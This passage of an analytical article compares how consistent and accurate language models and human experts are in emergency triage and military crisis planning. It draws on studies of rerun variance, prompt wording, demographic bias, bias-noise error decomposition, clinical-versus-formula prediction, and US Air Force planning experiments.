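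The study compares each model only with the physicians, but we can still work out from its table the minimum rate at which some models disagreed with each other. DeepSeek matched the physicians on 59% of patients and Grok on only 34%, so the two must have given different ratings to at least about a quarter of patients. The models differed even more on whether patients needed admission. Qwen identified about 79% of the patients whom the physicians admitted, and GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25%, so a hospital that replaced one with the other would have a very different system even if the interface stayed the same.

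All seven models date from 2025 and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the spread of their results is more informative than their ranking. Each model rated each patient once, so the results don't show how much of its disagreement with the physicians was due to chance. Between 2.1% (GPT-5 Thinking) and 9.6% (DeepSeek) of answers would have been unusable to a nurse, because the model named a clinic that did not exist or did not follow the required format. A model that disagreed with the physicians was not necessarily wrong, since their ratings are only a reference.

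### Changing the words

Yagubyan also wrote two sets of instructions that meant the same thing, one asking for "an impartial judge" and the other for a fair and unbiased evaluator who works step by step. Switching between them reversed the model's usual verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons. Hospitals tend to write instructions like these once and then forget them, but the instructions are as much a part of the system as the model is.

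The form of the answer may matter too. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health chatbot on 60 clinician-written cases, each under 16 sets of conditions. The chatbot undertriaged 52% of the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the testers made it choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot. They ran five newer models on 17 scenarios and concluded that the format caused the failures.

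If they are right, the 52% is weak evidence of how the chatbot performs for the public, and a model can give different answers about the same patient in an exam question and in conversation. A hospital therefore needs to test the system the way its nurses will use it, with their abbreviations and half-finished sentences.

### Changing one detail

Researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas used real patients' outcomes to test whether irrelevant details affect models' triage decisions. They used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked several models which patient in each pair should be seen first. With neutral summaries, the models picked the patient who later deteriorated at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one irrelevant detail to that patient's summary.

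Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on 221,556 comparisons. In up to 9.4% of them, describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department turned the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) likens this to the stigma that affects human assessments.

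The researchers described frequent visits in both neutral and stigmatising words, and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Frequent visits are arguably weak evidence about how ill someone is, but the extra harm is hard to defend because only the wording had changed.

Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, used a different kind of test and did find a consistent effect of race. They changed only the word for the patient's race in 120 real emergency cases. When five models worked alone, 6.2% to 10.6% of ratings differed by at least one ESI level between the Black and white versions of the same patient.

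Some of those ratings would have changed anyway, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the models' answers. But chance should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, and across the five models the Black version received the more urgent rating 462 times and the white version 112 times. The difference of 350, about 5% of the 7,200 comparisons, is a better estimate of the word's net effect than the share of all ratings that changed.

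Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before settling on an answer, hoping that individual errors will average out. Wang and colleagues tested such teams next, using five copies of a model connected in one of four ways. They ran each of the 20 combinations of model and team three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average rating was more urgent for the Black versions, and in the other three there was no difference. The gap was at most 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving a net seven patients in a hundred up by one level. The runs all used the same cases and the same five models, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent confirmations. Still, discussion is poorly suited to removing an error that all the copies share.

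Neither telling the last step of the process to be fair nor deleting every mention of race from what it received changed the gap by more than 0.02, because the earlier ratings already contained the difference. In a further experiment, the team's rating differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs. None of the 1,983 written explanations behind those ratings mentioned race, so a reviewer who read them one patient at a time would have found nothing wrong. Removing race from the notes before any copy read them did work, because it makes a difference between the versions impossible, and it barely affected accuracy. Real notes may still contain other clues to a patient's race.

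The two studies are compatible. Researchers at UT Southwestern looked for changes that harmed the patient who was about to deteriorate, and rating Black patients as more urgent would not count as such a change. That tendency is also the opposite of what Sax and colleagues found among nurses in California, where Black patients had a higher risk of being undertriaged. A hospital can't assume that a model shares its nurses' biases or is free of them.

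Sometimes it is unclear whether a detail is irrelevant. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three 2026 models the same symptoms, including a persistent headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, and varied only the patient's age and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 6.7% of young women to the emergency room and 96.7% of men of the same age. The figures were 6.7% and 66.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 0% and 23.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference disappeared at age 65.

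The models tended to diagnose the young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For the men, they kept a growth in the brain among the possibilities. Sex is evidence about which diagnosis is more likely, but Wong objects that a more likely diagnosis should not make a patient less urgent when the models rated the symptoms as similarly severe and had not ruled out the dangerous explanation. That seems right for triage, which happens before any scan. But it is a medical judgement, so before the models are tested, clinicians have to decide which details count as irrelevant.

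### Crisis simulations

Military crises often have no agreed right answer, so researchers have concentrated on whether models give the same answer. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, while the two newer models used more intelligence gathering and cyber operations. A command that upgraded its model would have received different advice, which by this measure was less like the experts' choices.

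Lamparth and colleagues also tried describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, but this made no significant difference to what the teams did. A model can therefore look stable because its output doesn't respond to a detail that should matter.

A fixed menu of actions can hide differences in the advice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, used a similar scenario but let five models answer in their own words. They scored each pair of answers from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). To interpret the scores, they altered ordinary texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in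 content.

At temperature 1, all five models scored well above that level on identical prompts. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese boats.

The researchers also set the temperature to 0 and reworded the prompt in 20 ways. The answers varied much less than in reruns at temperature 1, and for most models about as much as in reruns at 0.2. They still varied more than one would expect if they all meant the same thing. At normal settings, sampling therefore caused more inconsistency than rewording, but turning it off did not make the advice stable.

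Newer models still often change their answers when a prompt is repeated. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (August 2026) published about 380,000 answers from eight LLMs to questions on nuclear policy. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the choices ranged from doing nothing to using a nuclear weapon. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something short of that in others.

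The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so the reruns were not exact repeats. Order probably explains little of the variation, since the models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time. The subject made much more difference. When the question was whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons, all five answers agreed for 99% of prompts, nearly always against. Consistency on one kind of decision is therefore weak evidence of consistency on another.

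The more consistent models were not necessarily more cautious either. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats or strikes in more than a fifth of its answers. In 78% of those cases, it gave a non-nuclear answer to the same prompt in another run, so someone who asked only once could have mistaken a chance result for a consistent recommendation.

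On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The difference may be legitimate, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described the state's survival as at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues did not test people on the scenarios, so the benchmark can't show whether human advisers would be more consistent.

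Deadlines may also affect results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline and a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. There were only 21 games, and those with deadlines also had different storylines. Even so, a system that will face deadlines in use should be tested with them.

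### Where models are steadier than people

Models do not react to everything that sways people. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models on decisions with written rules in healthcare, finance and education. In one case the rules required a credit score of 680 and the applicant had 672, so the correct answer was to refuse. One version added a distressing story about losing a home, and another added a neutral passage of similar length, on a topic such as a botanical garden. Neither addition should change the answer.

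The emotional stories had almost no effect. Chun and Elkins report a Cohen's h (a measure of the gap between two proportions) of 0.003, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in earlier studies of people. If half of all applicants would normally succeed, an h of 0.3 would raise that share to about 65%, an h of 0.8 would raise it to about 86%, and an h of 0.003 would raise it by less than 0.2 percentage points. The human figures come from different experiments with different tasks, so the size of the difference is approximate, but it is too large to dismiss.

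The result also held when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore such stories. In another version, the researchers raised the credit score to 700 to check that the models would change their answer when they should. Across all cases, the models passed such checks 82% of the time. They were still easy to manipulate in other ways, and seven of the eight followed a bare instruction to approve the application regardless.

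How a case is described has little influence on a decision that follows a numerical rule, but it can have a lot on the second question of the ESI, whether the situation is high-risk. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that the odds of ChatGPT Health giving less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when the description played down the symptoms. An increase of that size would turn odds of 1 to 11 into slightly better than even. Models may well be steadier than a nurse when a relative is weeping at the desk, provided the decision follows an explicit rule, but there is less reason to expect this when the patient says it's probably nothing.

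### Another hospital's records

There is less evidence on the site-change test, although it shows whether a hospital can rely on results from elsewhere. The Thessaloniki records show how a model could go wrong at a new site. Vital signs were missing mostly for patients who were plainly not very ill, because staff did not routinely take a full set for them. A statistical model trained on those records could treat a blank as a good sign. At a hospital where nurses leave blanks because they are too busy, it would then consistently underrate some of the sickest patients.

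LLMs may be less vulnerable to this. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, compared them with conventional machine learning on emergency triage and found that LLMs were more robust when the data changed in character or was incomplete. This may be because LLMs learn from far more than one hospital's practices. If so, a hospital faces a trade-off, because the conventional model is the one that gives the same answer when rerun.

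### A short test protocol

A hospital could run all five tests in the following order. The numbers are reasonable starting points rather than an established standard.

1. Choose about 200 cases from the hospital's own records, including plenty on the border between levels 2 and 3. Fix the model version, the instructions and the temperature, and have clinicians write down which details should not matter.
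2. Run every case 10 times without changing anything. Run the borderline cases 30 times.
3. Have three nurses write up the same patients separately, and run each version 10 times.
4. Change one irrelevant detail at a time and run the cases again. Then change something that should matter, such as lowering the oxygen level to 85%.
5. Repeat the earlier steps with any model that might replace this one, and after every update.
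6. Run the system on another hospital's records and compare its ratings with what happened to the patients at each site.

A few matching answers are weak evidence that the machine is consistent. If one run in ten gives a different answer, five runs will still all agree 59% of the time. Thirty runs would reveal the inconsistency about 96% of the time.

The rerun result is the baseline for the rewording and irrelevant-detail tests. If two unchanged runs differ for 6% of patients, and a run with a changed detail differs from an unchanged one for 8%, the detail accounts for roughly 2 percentage points. The team should then check whether the changes mostly go in one direction. If they do, the system is biased with respect to that detail, even if the average rating has hardly moved. The team should also count changes from level 2 to level 3 separately.

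The remedy depends on which test the system fails. If ratings vary between identical runs, the hospital can lower the temperature or, if there is time, take the majority rating from several runs. If ratings change only when the notes are reworded, a structured form for the nurse's notes should help more than any change to the model. If a detail in the notes shifts ratings, the hospital can remove it before the notes reach the model, unless clinicians need the model to use it. If another version gives different ratings, each update needs the same checks as a new product. If the system fails at the second site, the hospital there has to adjust it to its own patients or do without it.

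The test includes a change that should alter the answer, to catch a system that is stable because it barely responds to the patient. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care. A program that recommended it for every patient would have been right half the time, and no rerun, rewording or irrelevant detail would have changed its answer.

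## Working out whether less variation means fewer errors

A hospital choosing between a program and its nurses has to know the right answers as well as how much each side's judgements vary. It also needs a way to combine bias and noise into a single measure of error, because the nurses may have more of one and the program more of the other.

### The error formula

In the invented noise audit, four nurses rated the patient with chest pain at 84, 68, 72 and 56 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average was 70 and their noise was 10. Suppose doctors later establish that the right rating was 67. The nurses' bias for this patient is then 3 points, and their individual errors are +17, +1, +5 and −11.

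The usual summary of errors like these is the mean squared error. Square each error and take the average: (289 + 1 + 25 + 121) ÷ 4 = 109. Squaring the bias and the noise and adding them gives the same number, 9 + 100 = 109. This always happens, for the following reason:

1. Every error is the group's bias plus the nurse's own distance from the group's average. Nurse A's error of 17 is 3 + 14.
2. Squaring that sum produces three terms: (3 + 14)² = 3² + (2 × 3 × 14) + 14².
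3. Now average each term over the four nurses. The 3² is the same for everyone and stays as bias². The squared distances average to 100, which is noise². The term in between is 6 times each nurse's distance from the average, and those distances cancel out (14 − 2 + 2 − 14 = 0), so it disappears.

That leaves the error formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Less noise means less error if the bias stays the same. A hospital that brings in software can't assume the bias will stay the same, because the software has its own bias.

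Squaring the errors is a choice that makes one error of 20 points count as much as four errors of 10. This suits emergencies fairly well, because one large mistake can do more damage than several small ones.

### A biased machine against noisy people

In an invented example, people rating severity from 0 to 100 have a bias of 3 and noise of 12, while a machine has a bias of 6 and noise of 2.

| Who rates the patient | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
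|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3 | 12 | 9 + 144 = 153 |
| The machine | 6 | 2 | 36 + 4 = 40 |
| The average of four independent people | 3 | 6 | 9 + 36 = 45 |

The machine's error is about a quarter of one person's, despite its larger bias. Its error is its bias squared plus 4, which exceeds the person's 153 only when the bias is above the square root of 149, or about 12.2. When people are this noisy, a machine can have four times their bias and still have a smaller error. But if the hospital's nurses had noise of only 5, their error would be 9 + 25 = 34, lower than the machine's. The result of the noise audit therefore affects whether the software is worth having.

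Averaging four people's ratings divides the noise² by four, because independent deviations partly cancel, but leaves the bias unchanged. The average of four ratings has nearly as low an error as the machine, and adding a fifth would reduce the error to about 38, lower than the machine's. Few emergency departments could spare five nurses for every patient, and the nurses would have to rate separately. If half of the noise² came from something that swayed all four people in the same direction, such as a colleague's remark, averaging their ratings would only reduce the error to 99.

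A constant bias is easier to remove than noise. If the hospital knows that the machine rates everyone 6 points too low, it can add 6 to every rating and the error falls from 40 to 4. It can't do the same for noise, because nobody knows whether the next nurse will rate too high or too low.

The correction works only if the bias is the same for every patient. Suppose a machine always rates chest pain 10 points too low and fever in the elderly 10 points too high. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, its average error is zero. It also has no noise, because it always gives the same case the same rating, yet every rating is wrong by 10 points and the mean squared error is 100. To detect this, the hospital has to apply the formula to each case separately and then average the results. GPT-5 Instant may have had a similar problem in Thessaloniki.

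### When a missed emergency costs more than a false alarm

The error formula gives equal weight to a rating that is 6 points too high and one that is 6 points too low. In triage, a rating that is too high gives a bed to someone who could have waited, while one that is too low may leave a dying patient in the waiting room.

Suppose the department immediately sees anyone with a rating of 60 or more, and that both the people and the machine in the table err towards less urgent ratings. If the ratings scatter in a bell curve, the share of patients whom each would wrongly leave waiting depends on how ill they are:

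| True severity | One person misses | The machine misses |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 28% | 2% |
| 64 | 47% | 84% |

The machine almost never misses a patient who is clearly ill. But it scores a patient whose true severity is 64 at about 58 nearly every time, so it misses most such patients despite its much lower mean squared error. If its bias were upward instead, it would catch almost all of them, but it would also call in 84% of patients whose true severity was 56.

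The hospital then has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, use a simple formula for this:

change in cost = (change in missed cases × cost of one) + (change in false alarms × cost of one)

A system might miss 10 fewer critically ill patients than the nurses do but raise 100 more false alarms. This reduces total harm if a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm (−200 + 100 = −100), but increases it if a missed case is only 5 times as harmful (−50 + 100 = +50).

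False alarms add up quickly because critical illness is rare. If 5% of 10,000 patients are critically ill, detecting an extra 1% of them means 5 fewer missed cases, while wrongly flagging an extra 1% of the other patients adds 95 false alarms. The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight, although the hundredth probably does more harm than the first in a department with only three free beds.

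### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success and violence. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Since the clinicians can hardly have done worse for lack of information, the comparison isolates how they combined it. It can't show whether bias or noise made them less accurate, though Meehl partly blamed systematic errors, such as ignoring how common an outcome is.

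In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The formulas did better than the clinicians in 63 studies, about as well in 65 and worse in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance in which the advantage of formulas was only 0.12 of a standard deviation.

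In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found a way to isolate noise. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Every patient also had an independent diagnosis. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's verdicts, right or wrong, from the 11 test scores. On new cases, nearly every formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

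The formula copied the clinician's mistaken weights along with the good ones, but applied them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein see noise as the only plausible explanation for the result. Such a formula also discards anything valid the clinician noticed beyond the test scores, so the gain shows that noise lowered the clinician's accuracy by more than the extra insight raised it.

Less variation doesn't mean fewer errors in every task. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a meta-analysis, reports that formulas modelled on human judgement did better than physicians who judged heart disease from patient profiles. However, the formulas did slightly worse than 40 general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and clearly worse than clinical experts estimating intelligence from inkblot tests.

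An equation from the same line of research, called the lens model, shows how consistency affects accuracy. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, set it out in full. Leaving aside any knowledge that a formula can't capture, it is:

accuracy = quality of the weights × predictability of the outcome × consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. If a judge's weights are nearly right (0.9), the outcome is moderately predictable (0.6) and the judge is fairly consistent (0.7), accuracy is 0.38. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.54. Even with perfect weights as well, it could not exceed 0.6, because the outcome is only that predictable. If the weights point the wrong way, accuracy is negative and more consistency makes the judgements worse.

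Yu and Kuncel tested how much consistency alone improves predictions. Psychologists with doctorates had scored 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then combined the seven scores into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced this last step with weights drawn at random, either one set for all candidates or a new set for each candidate, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The table shows the correlation between each method's overall ratings and supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

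| Method | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, same for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Adding up the seven scores | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Random weights that stayed the same for all candidates outperformed the experts in 77% of draws at Company A and in every draw for both samples at Company B. When the weights changed from one candidate to the next, they usually did worse than the experts, so the experts did know something about which qualities mattered. At Company B, the experts' inconsistency cancelled nearly all the benefit of that knowledge.

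The weights were not completely random, though, because Yu and Kuncel allowed only positive ones, so every formula treated a higher score as better. The formulas also depended on the psychologists' scores for the seven qualities. The experiment therefore supports having people score the qualities and a formula combine the scores, rather than doing without people. For triage, it suggests that a scoring rule with only roughly sensible weights may do well if everyone applies it the same way.

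Meehl used the term "broken-leg cue" for a rare fact that should override any formula. A formula may be good at predicting whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but not if that person has just broken a leg. Yu and Kuncel accept that experts can spot such facts, but doubt that this makes up for experts' lower accuracy on average, because the facts are rare and people tend to see them where they don't exist. In an emergency department, a single broken-leg cue can matter more than a small improvement in average accuracy, so the hospital needs to know how often its nurses are right when they override the formula.

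### When expert intuition deserves trust

Most of these studies concerned slow decisions about outcomes that are hard to predict. Gary Klein had studied fireground commanders, who seemed to make good decisions under extreme time pressure, and he distrusted formulas. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating the errors of intuition. They wrote their 2009 article together expecting to disagree, and ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

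- The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs that are reliably connected with what happens next.
- The expert must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Fire commanders usually considered only one option, although Klein had expected them to weigh up two. A commander would recognise the type of fire, think of an action that fitted it and imagine carrying it out. If the action seemed likely to work, the commander ordered it. If not, the commander adapted it or turned to the next most plausible action. Burning buildings show signs before they collapse, and commanders with more than a decade of experience have had many opportunities to learn them.

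Nurses in neonatal intensive care offer a closer parallel to triage. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A program built from the textbooks of the time would have lacked the unpublished cues, and one trained on adult records could have counted some of the cues as evidence against infection.

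Intuition is unreliable for predicting share prices and long-term political events because they offer hardly any valid cues. Misleading feedback can be as damaging as a lack of cues. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and made his predictions come true.

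An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because a mistaken intuition feels the same as a skilled one. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a study of treatment for self-injury, found no evidence that therapists were more accurate when they were more confident. The therapists were 63% accurate and a machine-learning model was 67% accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

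Vital signs and symptoms are valid cues to many emergencies, but triage nurses very rarely find out what happened to their patients. They probably develop reliable intuition for conditions that become obvious within minutes, such as a failing airway, and less reliable intuition for a heart attack that a colleague confirms four hours later. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. If so, a hospital should compare its nurses with a machine separately for each kind of patient, because an overall figure could hide the kinds for which the nurses are much better.

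Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to clearly outperform people when cues are so weak that people struggle to find them and use them consistently. They expect the same when outcomes are almost perfectly predictable and people fail only through lapses of attention. They add that an algorithm's developers must know which variables matter, and must have a reliable measure of the outcome and many similar past cases. Conditions must also be unlikely to change in a way that makes the algorithm obsolete, and the benefit must justify the cost. An emergency department has plenty of past cases, though its staff may struggle to say what the right triage level was. A commander in a new kind of conflict has few comparable cases and faces an enemy with a strong incentive to change the conditions.

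### Nurses and doctors against AI

Ashour and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of triage technology in October 2026. Four of these tested how well an AI model could predict which adults would deteriorate or need critical care. Their pooled AUC was 0.874. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In each study, the model's AUC was between 0.065 and 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

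A higher AUC means better ranking, which helps in deciding whom to see next, but AUC doesn't measure bias. If a model added 20 points to everyone's risk, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same. Part of the gap may also come from the scales rather than the nurses, because a model that gives a precise percentage can separate two patients whom a five-level scale has to put at the same level. The reviewers rated only one of 14 prediction-model studies as having a low risk of distorted results, and found that few had properly tested their models at other hospitals.

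Ashour and colleagues estimated that, in 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Depending on which ends of these ranges are combined, that is between about 1.2 and 10 extra false alarms for each additional patient caught. Many hospitals would accept either ratio. But these figures are projections, not observations from an emergency department, and they depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the hospital sets its threshold.

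The comparison by Albalawi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and two experienced emergency nurses the same 50 simulated patients:

| | Correct ESI level | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Nurse 1 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| Nurse 2 | 70% | 8% | 22% |

GPT-5.2 assigned the correct triage level to 36 patients, one more than Nurse 2, the better nurse. The "correct" level was the one that a triage nurse had assigned to the original patient. When Nurse 1 was marked wrong, she or he had disagreed with another nurse, and the disagreement could be due to noise in either nurse's judgement.

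The conversations between nurse and patient are a bigger problem, because the LLM that wrote them was given the correct level and instructions on how patients at each level should behave. Level 1 patients, for example, might be unconscious or barely responsive. GPT-5.2 chose the correct level in only 42% of the full set of 1,000 cases when it had the vital signs, main complaint and other structured data, and in about 71% when it also had the conversations. For level 1 patients, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 93%. Albalawi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the richer context. But when they checked 50 of the conversations against the records, they found no new clinical facts, so the conversations probably revealed the correct level. The nurses read the same conversations and could have picked up the same hints, but the model may have been better at picking them up.

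Doctors and nurses triaged more accurately than ChatGPT in a study at a hospital in Vilnius, which the European Society for Emergency Medicine publicised in *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025). Six doctors, 44 nurses and ChatGPT rated cases drawn from published reports, using the five categories of the Manchester Triage System. The doctors rated 70.6% of cases correctly, the nurses 65.5% and ChatGPT 50.4%. The researchers used version 3.5, which was already old at the time, so the result doesn't show how well current models would perform.

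The pattern of ChatGPT's errors is more useful than its score, and it shows a strong bias towards urgency. ChatGPT put 29% of cases in the most urgent category, compared with 9% for doctors and 9% for nurses. It put only 4% in the two least urgent categories, compared with 41% for each group of staff. ChatGPT was more accurate than the nurses in the most urgent category (27.3% against 9.3%), but it also used that category about three times as often, which could explain the whole advantage.

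All three sources report accuracy without dividing the errors into bias and noise. A hospital that wanted to know why its machine did better or worse could use the same cases for the noise audit and the rerun test, and use what later happened to the patients as the right answers. It could then calculate bias and noise for each case, and count the missed emergencies and false alarms at the threshold it uses. If the machine's errors were mostly a constant bias, adjusting the threshold might be enough. If the nurses' errors were mostly noise, a simple scoring rule might give much of the benefit of an AI model.

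### The US Air Force planning experiments

Military planning rarely has one right answer, but experts can judge whether a plan would work. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software teams had about two weeks to build planning tools. In DASH-2, held that summer, the tools recommended which weapons and aircraft to use to strike a set of targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), they produced recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people.

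Major General Robert Claude was less positive in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the tools wrote 10 plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three, but that some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

The two accounts are compatible if people's plans also failed fairly often. But even when a tool is as accurate as people, it can leave the commander with more to check. The Department of War mentions one case in which 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, three in ten recommendations are flawed, and someone has to identify them. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, far more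 than any staff could check in that time.

In DASH-3, in September, the tools also appeared to produce much better plans. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, Henley (2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans. The tools took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

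These figures compare the best tool with typical human output. Seven teams built tools, and the top scorer of seven will usually beat the average even if all the tools are equally good. If each tool had a true success rate of 80% and wrote 20 plans, the top scorer would get about 91% on average through luck alone. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but the comparison exaggerates what a commander could expect from a typical tool. It also leaves out how well the best human planners did.

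The experiment's conditions also favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations but had to plan across land, sea, space and cyberspace as well. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified approximations of their usual systems and had about 20 pages of new material to remember. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition include a chance to learn the task, which these participants had not had. The result is weak evidence about planners doing familiar work, though it may be a fair guide to a crisis that nobody has trained for.

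Both people and machines received the same briefing, but the company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet so that its software could use them. The time of under a minute excludes this work, which somebody would have to repeat whenever the briefing changed. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. That makes DASH-3 a poor test of whether the developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing these plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

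## Judging when uniform decisions help and when they harm

A program can make fewer errors on average than the people it advises and still do more harm. The average is the same whether hospitals make different mistakes or all make the same one at once. When many nurses follow one program, the noise in their ratings falls, which lowers the error calculated by the formula. But some of the differences between nurses had allowed them to catch each other's mistakes.

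### Conditions for and against

| | Favours uniform decisions | Counts against them |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Similar cases come up often | The case is rare |
| Feedback | Errors soon come to light | Nobody learns what happened |
| Right answer | Experts agree on it | Experts disagree about values |
| Information | The relevant facts are in the record | The system can't see important facts |
| Conditions | They are stable | They have changed since the system was built |
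| Other people | Patients with equal needs expect equal treatment | An opponent can learn the pattern |

Chest pain meets most of the conditions in the middle column. Emergency departments see it every day, and an electrocardiogram and blood tests soon show who was having a heart attack. If a shared rule for chest pain is wrong, someone should notice before long, and correcting it once helps every later patient.

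Rare illnesses are harder, although a shared system can make errors with them easier to detect. A pattern of symptoms that turns up once in 100,000 visits appears about every two years at a hospital with 50,000 visits a year, so no nurse there will learn to recognise it. Across 100 such hospitals, it appears 50 times a year. A flaw in the shared program could become visible within months if someone collects the outcomes from all of them, but otherwise the program will keep repeating the error.

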